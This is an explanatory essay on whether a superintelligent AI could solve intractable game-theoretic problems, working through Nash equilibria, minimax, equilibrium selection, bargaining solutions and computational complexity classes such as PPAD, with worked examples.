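# Can a superintelligent AI solve intractable game-theoretic problems?

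## The question and the ideas it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on everyone's choices. Mathematicians call any such situation a game, including chess, auctions, wage negotiations and wars. Some games are easy to work out, but many are so large, or depend so heavily on what the participants know and what they expect of one another, that nobody has found the best way to play them.

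A common expectation of advanced AI is that it would change this. An AI that reasons far better than people do could, on this view, take a hard bargaining problem or a military stand-off and quickly find the optimal solution, and people would then enjoy the gains. The expectation bundles together several claims that can fail separately. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. Hard strategic problems have optimal solutions.
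2. A superintelligent AI could compute those solutions fast.
3. It could obtain the information that the computation needs.
4. The solutions would work against the people, companies, states and AIs it actually faces.
5. So large benefits would follow.

More computing power helps with the calculations in a game-theoretic problem, but it helps much less with learning what other players privately value or predicting how they will behave. Computation alone cannot reveal what a painting is worth to a bidder who has reason to hide it, and a plan that is optimal against a perfectly rational enemy may work poorly against a frightened one.

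Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the optimal solution is also worth a lot. A chess player who is a queen down can find the best available move and still lose. Erik Hoel argues in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that some positions have no path to victory however clever the player, and that in a strategy game such as StarCraft, a minor change in the starting conditions could make winning impossible for a superintelligence. He also holds that intelligence often matters less as strategy games grow more complex, because noise makes predictions less accurate and numbers and resources start to decide the outcome. This second claim is stronger because it is about how particular games behave, and the existence of lost positions does not establish it.

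### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game has players, and each player has a set of strategies, which are complete plans for what to do. Every combination of strategies, one per player, gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. In a football penalty kick, the kicker aims left or right, the keeper dives left or right (both as the kicker sees it), and they choose at the same moment. In this invented example, the kicker is stronger on the left, and each cell gives the chance of a goal.

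| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims left | 50% | 90% |
| Kicker aims right | 90% | 30% |

The kicker's payoff is the chance of a goal, and the keeper's payoff is the same number with a minus sign. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game.

Neither player can safely settle on one side. If the kicker always aims left, the keeper will dive left; the kicker then does better on the right, the keeper follows, and the kicker switches back. Each player can instead use a mixed strategy, which picks among actions with set probabilities. If the kicker aims left 60% of the time and the keeper dives left, the chance of a goal is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66%. If the keeper dives right, it is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%, which is also 66%. By similar arithmetic, if the keeper dives left 60% of the time, the chance of a goal is 66% wherever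 the kicker aims. When both play this way, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies, one per player, for which this is true is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

Bargaining, trade and most wars are general-sum games, in which players can gain or lose together. Suppose two companies, A and B, must agree on how to divide a joint profit of 10, and each can bargain hard or soft. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

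| | B bargains soft | B bargains hard |
|---|---|---|
| A bargains soft | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| A bargains hard | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

The even split is not an equilibrium, since either company could gain 2 by switching to hard bargaining. The game has three equilibria. In the first, A bargains hard and B soft, and in the second, the roles are reversed. In the third, each company bargains hard with probability 40%, so the deal collapses 16% of the time and each company's expected payoff is 4.2. Nash (1950) noted in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but can differ between equilibria in other games.

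Nash's main result in that short paper is that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may mix. He takes any combination of strategies and collects all the combinations in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies in the original. He says that these combinations "counter" the original, and an equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. A blend of best responses is again a best response, and the collections satisfy a continuity condition as the original combination varies. Under those conditions, a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some combination belongs to its own collection.

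This argument does not give a fast way to find the equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) describes Nash's 1951 version of the proof, which relies on a related theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, as nonconstructive. So Nash's theorem supports the premise that solutions exist, at least if an equilibrium counts as a solution, but it does not settle the premise about computing them.

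### How running time grows

Both tables above have four cells, but a game with very simple rules can have an enormous table. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. When the same two players repeat this n times, a strategy has to specify a move for every possible history. *Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) gives the number of strategies as 2 to the power (2ⁿ − 1). That is more than two billion with five rounds and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ with ten, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Listing and comparing them all is infeasible, so any practical method has to exploit some structure in the game.

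Computer scientists judge such methods by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, which they usually write as n. The size might be the number of cities on a route or items in an auction.

| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| n! (1 × 2 × … × n) | 3,628,800 | about 3.0 × 10⁶⁴ | about 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ |

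A computer that performs a billion steps per second finishes 2⁵⁰ steps in about 13 days and 2¹⁰⁰ steps in about 40 trillion years. A computer a billion times faster would still need about 40,000 years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. For a method that takes 2ⁿ steps on an input of size n, a billionfold speed-up increases the input size it can handle in the same time by only about 30 units, whereas a method that takes n² steps could handle inputs more than 30,000 times larger.

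A better algorithm can therefore save far more time than a faster machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares two problems about whole numbers. Euclid's method checks whether two numbers share a factor in at most about five steps per decimal digit. Factoring a single number by trying every smaller number in turn takes a number of divisions proportional to the number itself. At one division per second, a number with just 60 binary digits could take longer than the age of the universe. Faster factoring methods exist, but nobody has published one for ordinary computers that is nearly as fast as Euclid's method.

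### Complexity classes

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. These problems are conventionally called tractable. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game is in this class if the input is the full payoff table. A problem is intractable if it has been proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, or if it has none assuming a named conjecture is true.

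NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, whether or not it can find them that fast. For example, a computer can quickly check that a proposed tour visits every city on a map and stays within a travel budget, but every known general method of finding such a tour can take exponential time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. No one knows whether such an algorithm exists, which is the question of whether P equals NP, but most complexity theorists expect that none does. Problems that are NP-hard and also belong to NP are called NP-complete. Halpern cites a 1989 proof by Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel that one such problem is deciding whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player gets at least a stated payoff.

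Finding an equilibrium with no conditions attached is a different sort of problem, because Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. It belongs to PPAD, a class of problems for which a specific combinatorial principle guarantees a solution (Goldberg 2011, *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*). The principle concerns a vast network of one-way paths in which every junction has at most one way in and one way out. If a walker starts at a junction with a way out and no way in, the path must end somewhere, but the walker may have to pass exponentially many junctions to reach that end, and nobody knows a general shortcut. PPAD consists of the problems that can be translated into finding such an end, and computing a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of them. Researchers believe that these hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm but are still easier than NP-complete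 problems, though they have proved neither claim.

EXPTIME contains the problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that the hardest problems in EXPTIME are outside P. One of these hardest problems is deciding whether White can force a win from a given position in chess generalised to an n × n board.

These classes describe problems, not the machines that work on them. Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that the relative difficulty of computing a function is intrinsic to that function (*Computational Complexity*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). A smarter machine cannot move a problem into P, but it might discover a polynomial-time algorithm that people have missed, which would show that the problem was in P all along. No proof rules this out for the NP-hard problems that are in NP or for any problem in PPAD, but a proof does rule it out for the hardest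 problems in EXPTIME.

### Worst cases and typical inputs

These classifications all concern the worst case. Theorists rate an algorithm by the largest number of steps it needs on any input of a given size, so one family of difficult inputs is enough to make a problem count as hard, even if nearly every input in practice is easy.

In a combinatorial auction, for example, bidders bid on bundles of items. An owner of radio stations may value licences in two neighbouring cities at more than the sum of what each is worth alone. Choosing which bids to accept to raise the most money is NP-complete, and unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible revenue. Yet Halpern reports that some algorithms seem to work well in practice, and that an auctioneer who stops them early usually has a good allocation.

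The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* takes this argument further and concludes that complexity theory has nothing practical to offer about the bounds on AI, because its results mainly concern deterministic, fully general methods as inputs grow without limit. That description of the results is fair, but the conclusion seems too strong, because exponential growth is already a practical obstacle at n = 100 and some real inputs may be among the hard ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take a more moderate position in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. They hold that the limits of practical computation apply to advanced AI too, but that these are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation. Applying this to games takes some extra care, because an opponent supplies part of the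 input and may want it to be hard.

### "Superintelligent" and "super-general"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), describing it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain does. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard by comparing superintelligence with such groups. Their superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

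Both definitions are relative to people, but whether a solution is optimal doesn't depend on who is looking for it. An AI could therefore meet either definition and still fall well short of the optimum in games that people play badly.

"Super-general" refers to breadth. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that generality comes in degrees: humans learn a far wider range of tasks than a chess program does, but not everything that is physically possible. A super-general AI would be much more general than humans. The theoretical limit is AIXI, a mathematical agent that achieves the highest possible average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI does not do best in every single environment, and that no computer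 can run it; real systems can only approximate it. In games, the standard version of AIXI cannot consider the possibility that its opponent is another AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this.

### Three meanings of "solve"

In the strictest sense, solving a game means finding the exact optimum. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues did this for checkers in 2007, when they showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

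A looser sense requires only something close to the optimum. Suppose the kicker and the keeper from the earlier example both choose sides by tossing a coin, which gives a 65% chance of a goal. The kicker could raise it to 70% by always aiming left, and the keeper could cut it to 60% by always diving right. Neither can gain more than 5 percentage points by deviating alone, so the two coin tosses form an approximate equilibrium. The permitted gain, here 5 points, is usually written ε. Against the keeper's best counter-strategy, always diving right, a coin-tossing kicker scores 60% of the time, instead of the 66% that optimal play guarantees. Game theorists call this loss of 6 points the strategy's exploitability.

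People also use "solve" to mean only that a program plays better than any human. Chess programs do, although nobody knows whether perfect play in chess ends in a draw. Outside zero-sum games, "better" is harder to define. King's College London's *New research could reshape our understanding of AI*, a news item about the work of the game theorist Mehmet Ismail, notes that economic and political life mostly consists of general-sum situations, where winning is not always clearly defined. Ismail offers a formal test in *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022). When a superhuman AI and a human play repeatedly and swap roles, the AI must earn more than the human in at least one game and must not earn less in any. Human experts must also judge that its strategy is not below average in any game. Ismail concedes that this last condition is partly subjective.

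He includes it because of cases like the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the total at stake grows. On the final turn, a player earns more by stopping. The player who moves just before can foresee this and so should stop too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, back to the first. In experiments, the great majority of people continue past the first move and earn much more as a result. An AI that computed the exact equilibrium and followed it would stop immediately and earn less than the average human player.

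## What counts as an optimal solution

The first premise of the argument is that hard strategic problems have optimal solutions. This is true in a very strong sense for two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, as John von Neumann proved in 1928 with the minimax theorem.

### The value of a zero-sum game

In the game below, each cell gives the amount that the column player pays the row player.

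| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

If the row player has to announce a row first, the column player can always respond with a column that gives the row player −1, so the row player can guarantee only −1. If the column player has to announce first, the best choice is the right column, which loses 1. Being predictable hurts both players, and there is a gap of 2 between the guarantees of −1 and 1.

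The gap closes when the players can randomize. If the row player picks the top row with probability p, the average payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against the left column and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against the right. The first number rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 2/5. A row player who picks top 2/5 of the time and bottom 3/5 of the time averages 1/5, whichever column the opponent chooses. By the same arithmetic, a column player who picks left 2/5 of the time holds the row player's average to 1/5 on either row. The most the row player can guarantee is therefore 1/5, which is called the value of the game.

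By the minimax theorem, the two guarantees also meet in every other game of this family. Von Stengel's *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) gives a standard proof, which treats each player's task as a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The row player looks for the highest floor, an amount that the row player's average payoff reaches or exceeds against every column. The column player looks for the lowest ceiling, an amount that this average payoff does not exceed for any row. The two programs are "duals" of each other, so no floor exceeds any ceiling, and by the duality theorem of linear programming the highest floor equals the lowest ceiling.

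*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) draws out some consequences. A player can reveal an optimal mix in advance without losing anything, provided the actual draw stays secret. The pairs of optimal mixes are exactly the Nash equilibria, which is why, as Nash noted, all of them give the same payoffs. Any optimal mix for one player is therefore in equilibrium with any optimal mix for the other, so the players don't need to coordinate.

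The guarantee holds against any opponent. So in such a game, even a superintelligent AI can't earn more than the value on average against a person who plays the optimal mix.

All this holds only for two-player games. Roughgarden's lectures show how to turn any two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as two-player general-sum games.

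### Safe play and exploitative play

Even with two players, the strategy with the best guarantee may not do best against a particular opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random a third of the time scores 0 on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. Always playing paper would beat that opponent every round.

Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4 per round. But the bias might be a trap, and if the opponent switches to scissors, paper loses every round. If those are the only two possibilities, paper is worth playing only if the player is more than 80% sure that the bias is real.

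"Optimal" can therefore mean the best guarantee or the best result against a particular opponent. A strategy with zero exploitability may still win much less than it could against a particular opponent. Halpern and Pass (2014) observe in *Algorithmic Rationality* that rock-paper-scissors champions clearly do not randomise evenly, since they could not hope to outscore an opponent that way. Roughgarden also mentions a robot hand at the University of Tokyo that wins every time by using a very fast camera to see the human's move and then responding. Its advantage comes from information and speed, not from a better strategy for the original game.

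### Several equilibria at once

In general-sum games, the players may have to coordinate on one of several equilibria. A well-known example is the stag hunt, which van Damme and Carlsson trace to Jean-Jacques Rousseau in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993). Two hunters separately decide whether to hunt a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone.

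| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has three equilibria: both hunters go for the stag, both go for hares, or each goes for the stag with probability 3/4. The third is an equilibrium because hunting the stag then has an expected payoff of 3/4 × 4 = 3, the same as hunting hares, so each hunter is indifferent between them. Their choices then fail to match 37.5% of the time. Unlike in a zero-sum game, strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. If one hunter goes for the stag and the other for hares, the first gets nothing.

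Payoff dominance and risk dominance favor different equilibria here. The stag equilibrium is payoff dominant, meaning that it is better for both players than the alternatives. The hare equilibrium is risk dominant. In two-player games of this kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. A hunter who deviates alone loses 1 from the stag equilibrium and 3 from the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 × 1 and 3 × 3. With these losses, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff only for a hunter who is more than 75% confident that the other will do the same.

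Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the risk with a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium and would leave both of you better off, but Van Damme and Carlsson suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking to the stranger.

### Attempts to choose one equilibrium

In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a general method for choosing an equilibrium. According to van Damme's reconstruction in *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), they wanted a theory that recommends exactly one strategy to each player, gives no player a reason to disobey, and depends only on the game's mathematical structure.

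Harsanyi and Selten's test for risk dominance starts with players who know that either both will hunt the stag or both will hunt hares, but not which. Each player will hunt the stag if they are more than 75% confident that the other will. An onlooker who considers all levels of confidence equally likely would therefore expect each player to hunt the stag with probability 1/4. Given that expectation, both players do best to hunt hares. The test then gradually replaces the initial expectation with what the other player actually plans to do. In this game the plans never change, so the process ends at the hare equilibrium.

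They still ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so their final answer is stag. Van Damme does not find their arguments for this ranking fully convincing, and Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. Letting the hunters talk first may not help them coordinate on stag. Van Damme repeats an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann about a version in which two hare hunters get only 2 each. In that version, a hunter who plans to hunt hares still gains if the other goes for the stag. Both hunters therefore have a reason to promise to hunt the stag whatever they plan to do, so the promise carries no information.

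With more than two hunters, different selection theories give different answers. Van Damme and Carlsson compare their own theory with three others: Werner Güth's, Güth and Kalkofen's, and Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 1, a hare is worth x, and the stag escapes unless everyone takes part. Their formulas then imply that the hunters choose the stag when x is below these thresholds.

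| Theory | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harsanyi and Selten (risk dominance) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Van Damme and Carlsson | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Güth and Kalkofen | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

If there are ten hunters and a hare is worth 0.15, two of these theories favour the stag and two favour hares.

Van Damme and Carlsson's own theory assumes that each hunter has a slightly inaccurate estimate of x. A hunter whose estimate is above 1 goes for hares. One whose estimate is just below 1 thinks it likely that somebody else's is above 1, and so goes for hares too. The same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates, down to 1 divided by the number of hunters. But if the uncertainty is instead that each hunter independently has a small chance of coming across an unusually valuable hare, hunting the stag can remain an equilibrium even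 when x is high. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that which model is right depends on the context.

An AI could evaluate all four formulas instantly, but to choose between them it would need to know about the situation and what the other players take for granted. People do not reliably follow these criteria. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* describes an experiment in which only half the subjects chose the strategy that both payoff dominance and risk dominance favoured.

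### Two equally clever players

The bargaining game between companies A and B is even harder because each company prefers a different equilibrium, the one where it bargains hard and gets 7.

This game is symmetric, and van Damme notes that the kind of theory Harsanyi and Selten wanted must give a symmetric game a symmetric solution. That excludes both equilibria in which one company gets 7 and the other gets 3, leaving only the mixed equilibrium, in which each averages 4.2. Two perfect reasoners who followed such a theory would do worse than two ordinary negotiators who split the profit evenly out of habit. Making both reasoners more intelligent would not help, because they would still have the same reasons and reach the same conclusion. To get 7 and 3, they would need a way to decide which company gets more, such as a custom that the older firm gets the larger share.

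Listing a game's equilibria can also be difficult. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves that determining whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, even for symmetric two-player games.

### Repeated games

Repeating a game usually adds many equilibria. Game theorists call the basic result the folk theorem because they knew it by the 1950s but nobody had published it. It applies to a game that the same players repeat forever, when each cares about their long-run average payoff. A set of average payoffs, one per player, can arise in equilibrium if some pattern of play produces it and each player gets at least as much as they could secure if all the others tried to hold them down.

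In the bargaining game, the worst A can do to B is to bargain hard every time. B's best reply is to bargain soft and take 3, so 3 is the minimum for B and, by symmetry, for A. Every pair of averages that gives both companies at least 3 and totals at most 10 is therefore an equilibrium outcome. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle with corners at (3, 3), (7, 3) and (3, 7).

Each company keeps to such an arrangement because the other threatens to punish it for deviating. Suppose the companies alternate between a round in which A gets 7 and B gets 3 and a round in which each gets 5, so that A averages 6 and B averages 4. If B bargains hard in a round when each should get 5, it gains 2 once. A then bargains hard in every later round, and B can get at most 3 per round, 1 less than its earlier average. A faces the same kind of threat from B. The threats are believable because it is an equilibrium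 of a single round for one company to bargain hard and the other soft. Similar threats can sustain an average of 4 for A and 6 for B, or 3.5 for each, which wastes an average of 3 of the 10 per round.

Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proved a version of the folk theorem in 1976 that allows only threats the players would actually carry out, according to the HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought. Even with this restriction, a great many equilibria remain. Equilibrium theory alone therefore gives the least guidance in long-running relationships such as trade and diplomacy, where people might most want an AI's help.

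### Rival meanings of "optimal"

Aumann had introduced a different solution concept, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator or a shared device picks a combination of strategies at random and tells each player only their own part. This is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from their part while the others follow theirs. Companies A and B could toss a coin, with A bargaining hard on heads and B on tails. Neither has a reason to disobey, no deal collapses, and each averages 5. The coin breaks a symmetry that the companies could not break by reasoning alone. But correlated equilibrium does not reduce the number of solutions, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

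Bargaining solutions belong to cooperative game theory. According to the scientific background to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, cooperative theory starts from the binding agreements that players could make, while non-cooperative theory starts from their strategies. Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximizes the product of the players' gains compared with having no deal. If A and B get nothing without a deal, an even split of 10 gives 5 × 5 = 25, which beats 7 × 3 = 21. If A could earn 2 elsewhere, the rule gives A 6 and B 4, so each gains 4.

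Other reasonable rules give different answers. Suppose that neither company has an outside option and that B can use at most 4 of the 10. Nash's rule gives A 6 and B 4. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party should get the same fraction of the most it could get, which here gives A about 7.1 and B about 2.9. Both rules divide the full 10 and differ only in how they define a fair compromise.

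For the original bargaining game, played once, the concepts compare as follows.

| Meaning of "optimal" | Payoffs to A and B | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Best guarantee (bargain soft) | At least 3 each; 5, 5 if both do it | Nothing about the other company |
| Nash equilibrium | 7, 3 or 3, 7 or an average of 4.2, 4.2 | Expectations that match |
| Correlated equilibrium with a coin | Average of 5, 5 | A signal that both companies see |
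| Nash's bargaining rule | 5, 5 | A contract that someone enforces |

A person can work out every row in a few minutes, so a lack of computing power is not why the companies can't agree on an answer.

### When computation has a cost

None of these concepts accounts for the effort of computing a strategy. Halpern and Pass illustrate the problem with a game for one player, who sees a large odd number and can guess whether it is prime. A correct guess earns $2, a wrong guess costs $1,000, and declining to guess earns $1. In standard theory, the player should always work out the answer. But if the number is long enough, the extra dollar isn't worth the computation, and it is better to decline.

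In one model, players choose programs instead of strategies, and each player's payoff can depend on how long the programs run or how complex they are. The optimal choice then depends on the machine running the programs. A faster computer makes more calculation worthwhile, but there is still a point beyond which further calculation is not.

This change can also eliminate equilibria. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, 1 is subtracted from a player's payoff for using a program that always plays the same move, and 2 for using one that randomises. Neither player can randomise in equilibrium, because some fixed move would do at least as well against the opponent and have less subtracted. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them can do better by changing to the move that beats the other's, so no equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem does not apply, because it requires that players can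 randomise without reducing their payoffs.

This example is a fairly weak objection to the first premise. Halpern and Pass show that an equilibrium exists under natural conditions, such as free randomisation, and that an approximate equilibrium can be nearly as good. In another variant, the first 10,000 steps are free and the players randomise by tossing fair coins. Fair coins cannot produce a probability of exactly 1/3 in a limited number of tosses, so again there is no exact equilibrium. But a player can come very close by tossing twice, starting again after two tails, and assigning one move to each of the other three results. This fails only if all 10,000 tosses come up tails, a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

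A more important limitation is that Halpern and Pass count the computation needed to run a program against a player's payoff, but not the computation needed to find the best program. In a hard strategic problem, finding it may take most of the computation.

In their model, an optimal strategy can also depend on the opponent's computing power. Professional tennis players switch between serving left and right too often to be truly random. That can be good enough if spotting the pattern would take the receiver too much effort. The same serves could lose against an AI that spots the pattern easily.

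### What an adviser can still do

One reply to these difficulties is that good advice does not require a universal definition of a solution. Given a client's goal and an adviser's beliefs about what the other players will do, every option has an expected payoff, and if there are finitely many options, at least one is best. In the stag hunt, the client should hunt the stag if the other hunter is more than 75% likely to do so, and hunt hares otherwise. The adviser does not need a theory of equilibrium selection. This preserves a modest version of the first premise, that in any finite game an optimal choice exists relative to a goal and a set of beliefs.

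The recommendation depends heavily on the adviser's beliefs, however. An adviser who puts the probability at 74% recommends hares and one who puts it at 76% recommends the stag, and the payoffs don't determine who is right. Evidence about the other hunter might, unless that hunter has an equally good adviser. Each adviser then has to predict the other's recommendation, which depends on the other's prediction of theirs. It is consistent for both to recommend the stag and also for both to recommend hares, so the selection problem returns.

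Advising one client is also a narrower task than finding the best solution to a conflict. Someone who asks an AI to settle a wage dispute optimally has to say how much each side's gains count, or let the AI decide. A more intelligent AI could predict what each choice would lead to, but the parties might still disagree about which to make.

An adviser that both sides trust could do more, because its recommendation can change what they expect of each other. If both hunters hear an AI recommend hunting the stag, and each believes the other will follow the advice, neither has a reason to do anything else, and both get 4 instead of 3. This benefit depends on trust, since the better equilibrium was already easy to find. If the AI advised company A to bargain hard and company B to bargain soft, the outcome would be just as stable, but B would get only 3 and would have good reason to look for another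 adviser.

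## How much computation it takes to solve a game

The games in the previous section have so few strategies that a person can solve them by hand. The second premise of the argument, that a superintelligent AI could compute solutions fast, is about games with thousands of strategies or far more. How much computation it takes to solve those games depends heavily on the kind of solution sought and on whether the input is a full payoff table or only a short set of rules.

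### Zero-sum games as linear programs

In the penalty kick, the kicker wants the mix that guarantees the highest chance of a goal whatever the keeper does. Let x be the probability of aiming left, y the probability of aiming right and v the guaranteed percentage. The kicker's problem is to make v as large as possible under these constraints:

- v ≤ 50x + 90y, because the keeper may dive left
- v ≤ 90x + 30y, because the keeper may dive right
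- x + y = 1, with neither x nor y below zero

The solution is x = 0.6, y = 0.4 and v = 66, the same equilibrium as before. Two constraints are enough to cover the keeper's infinitely many mixes, because against a known mix of kicks, some single dive always does at least as well as any mixture of dives. Similarly, a game with m rows and n columns becomes a program with m + 1 unknowns and about n constraints, so the program is hardly larger than the payoff table.

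*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) recounts how such programs became tractable. George Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow, and almost every known version of it takes exponentially many steps on some specially built inputs. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different method, the ellipsoid algorithm, always finishes in polynomial time, and Narendra Karmarkar soon found a faster one. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later helped explain why the simplex method still works well in practice by showing that, for one version of it, small random changes to any input make the expected number of steps polynomial.

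Players can also approach an equilibrium of a zero-sum game without solving a linear program. In smooth fictitious play, which Roughgarden describes, two players play the game repeatedly, and each gives more probability to the actions that would have done best against the opponent's past play. Their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of actions, divided by ε². Going from a thousand actions to a million about doubles the number of rounds.

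The second premise is true for two-player zero-sum games with a written-out payoff table, and it was true long before advanced AI existed.

### Two-player general-sum games

This method does not work for the bargaining game between companies A and B, because B is not trying to minimise A's payoff. Each company's mix has to be a best response to the other's, according to that company's own payoffs. Both mixes are unknown, and the conditions contain products of these unknowns, which a linear program does not allow.

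The products disappear once someone guesses each player's support, the set of actions the player uses with positive probability. Suppose that both companies use both actions, and that B bargains soft with probability q. A is willing to mix only if soft and hard bargaining give it the same expected payoff, so 5q + 3(1 − q) = 7q, which gives q = 0.6. This linear equation reproduces the equilibrium in which each company bargains hard 40% of the time. In larger games too, linear programming recovers the exact probabilities from a correct guess of the two supports.

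An exhaustive search would try every pair of supports. If each player has n actions, each has 2ⁿ − 1 possible supports, so there are (2ⁿ − 1)² pairs.

| Actions per player | Pairs of supports | Time at a billion pairs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,046,529 | about 1 millisecond |
| 20 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 18 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 37 years |
| 50 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

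A search can skip many of these pairs because both players use the same number of actions in any equilibrium, except in degenerate games, where certain payoffs tie. At n = 50, that still leaves about 10²⁹ pairs.

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a much better method in 1964. It starts from an artificial position and changes the supports by one action at a time. Each step determines the next, and the method never returns to an earlier position and can stop only at an equilibrium. On some games it takes exponentially many steps. Typical games may be easier. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Bárány, Vempala and Vetta that a polynomial-time method can find an equilibrium of a random two-player game.

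### The End-of-the-Line problem

The Lemke–Howson path is one example of the networks of one-way paths that define PPAD. The formal problem, called End-of-the-Line, has these parts:

1. Every junction has a name made of n binary digits, so there are 2ⁿ junctions.
2. Two small circuits describe the network. Given a junction's name, one outputs a successor and the other outputs a predecessor.
3. A path leads from v to w only if the first circuit maps v to w and the second maps w back to v. No junction can then have more than one way in or one way out.
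4. Junction 00…0 has a way out but no way in.
5. The task is to find any other junction where a path starts or stops.

With n = 3, for example, the circuits might describe a path 000 → 101 → 011 → 110, a separate path 010 → 111, and a loop between 001 and 100. The three correct answers are 110, 010 and 111. With n = 100, the circuits can still be small, but the path from the starting junction may pass through almost 2¹⁰⁰ others.

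Suppose an algorithm can only feed names into the circuits and read the results. Each query reveals at most three junctions, and the end could always be among those not yet seen. Roughgarden uses this to show that the number of queries must grow in proportion to 2ⁿ in the worst case, even for algorithms that make random choices. The proof does not cover algorithms that inspect the circuits' inner workings. Nobody has found a general method for exploiting that information or proved that none exists. A superintelligent AI would have to find such a method to make equilibria easy to compute.

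Finding an equilibrium reduces to End-of-the-Line through a chain of older results. Nash's 1951 proof uses a continuous function that shifts combinations of mixed strategies towards better responses and leaves only the equilibria in place. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the function has such a fixed point. When a continuous function acts on a triangle, one can approximate a fixed point by cutting the triangle into tiny triangles and colouring each corner red, green or blue according to the direction in which the function moves it. If a tiny triangle has corners of all three colours, the function moves nearby points in conflicting directions, and because it is continuous, it must barely move the points in between.

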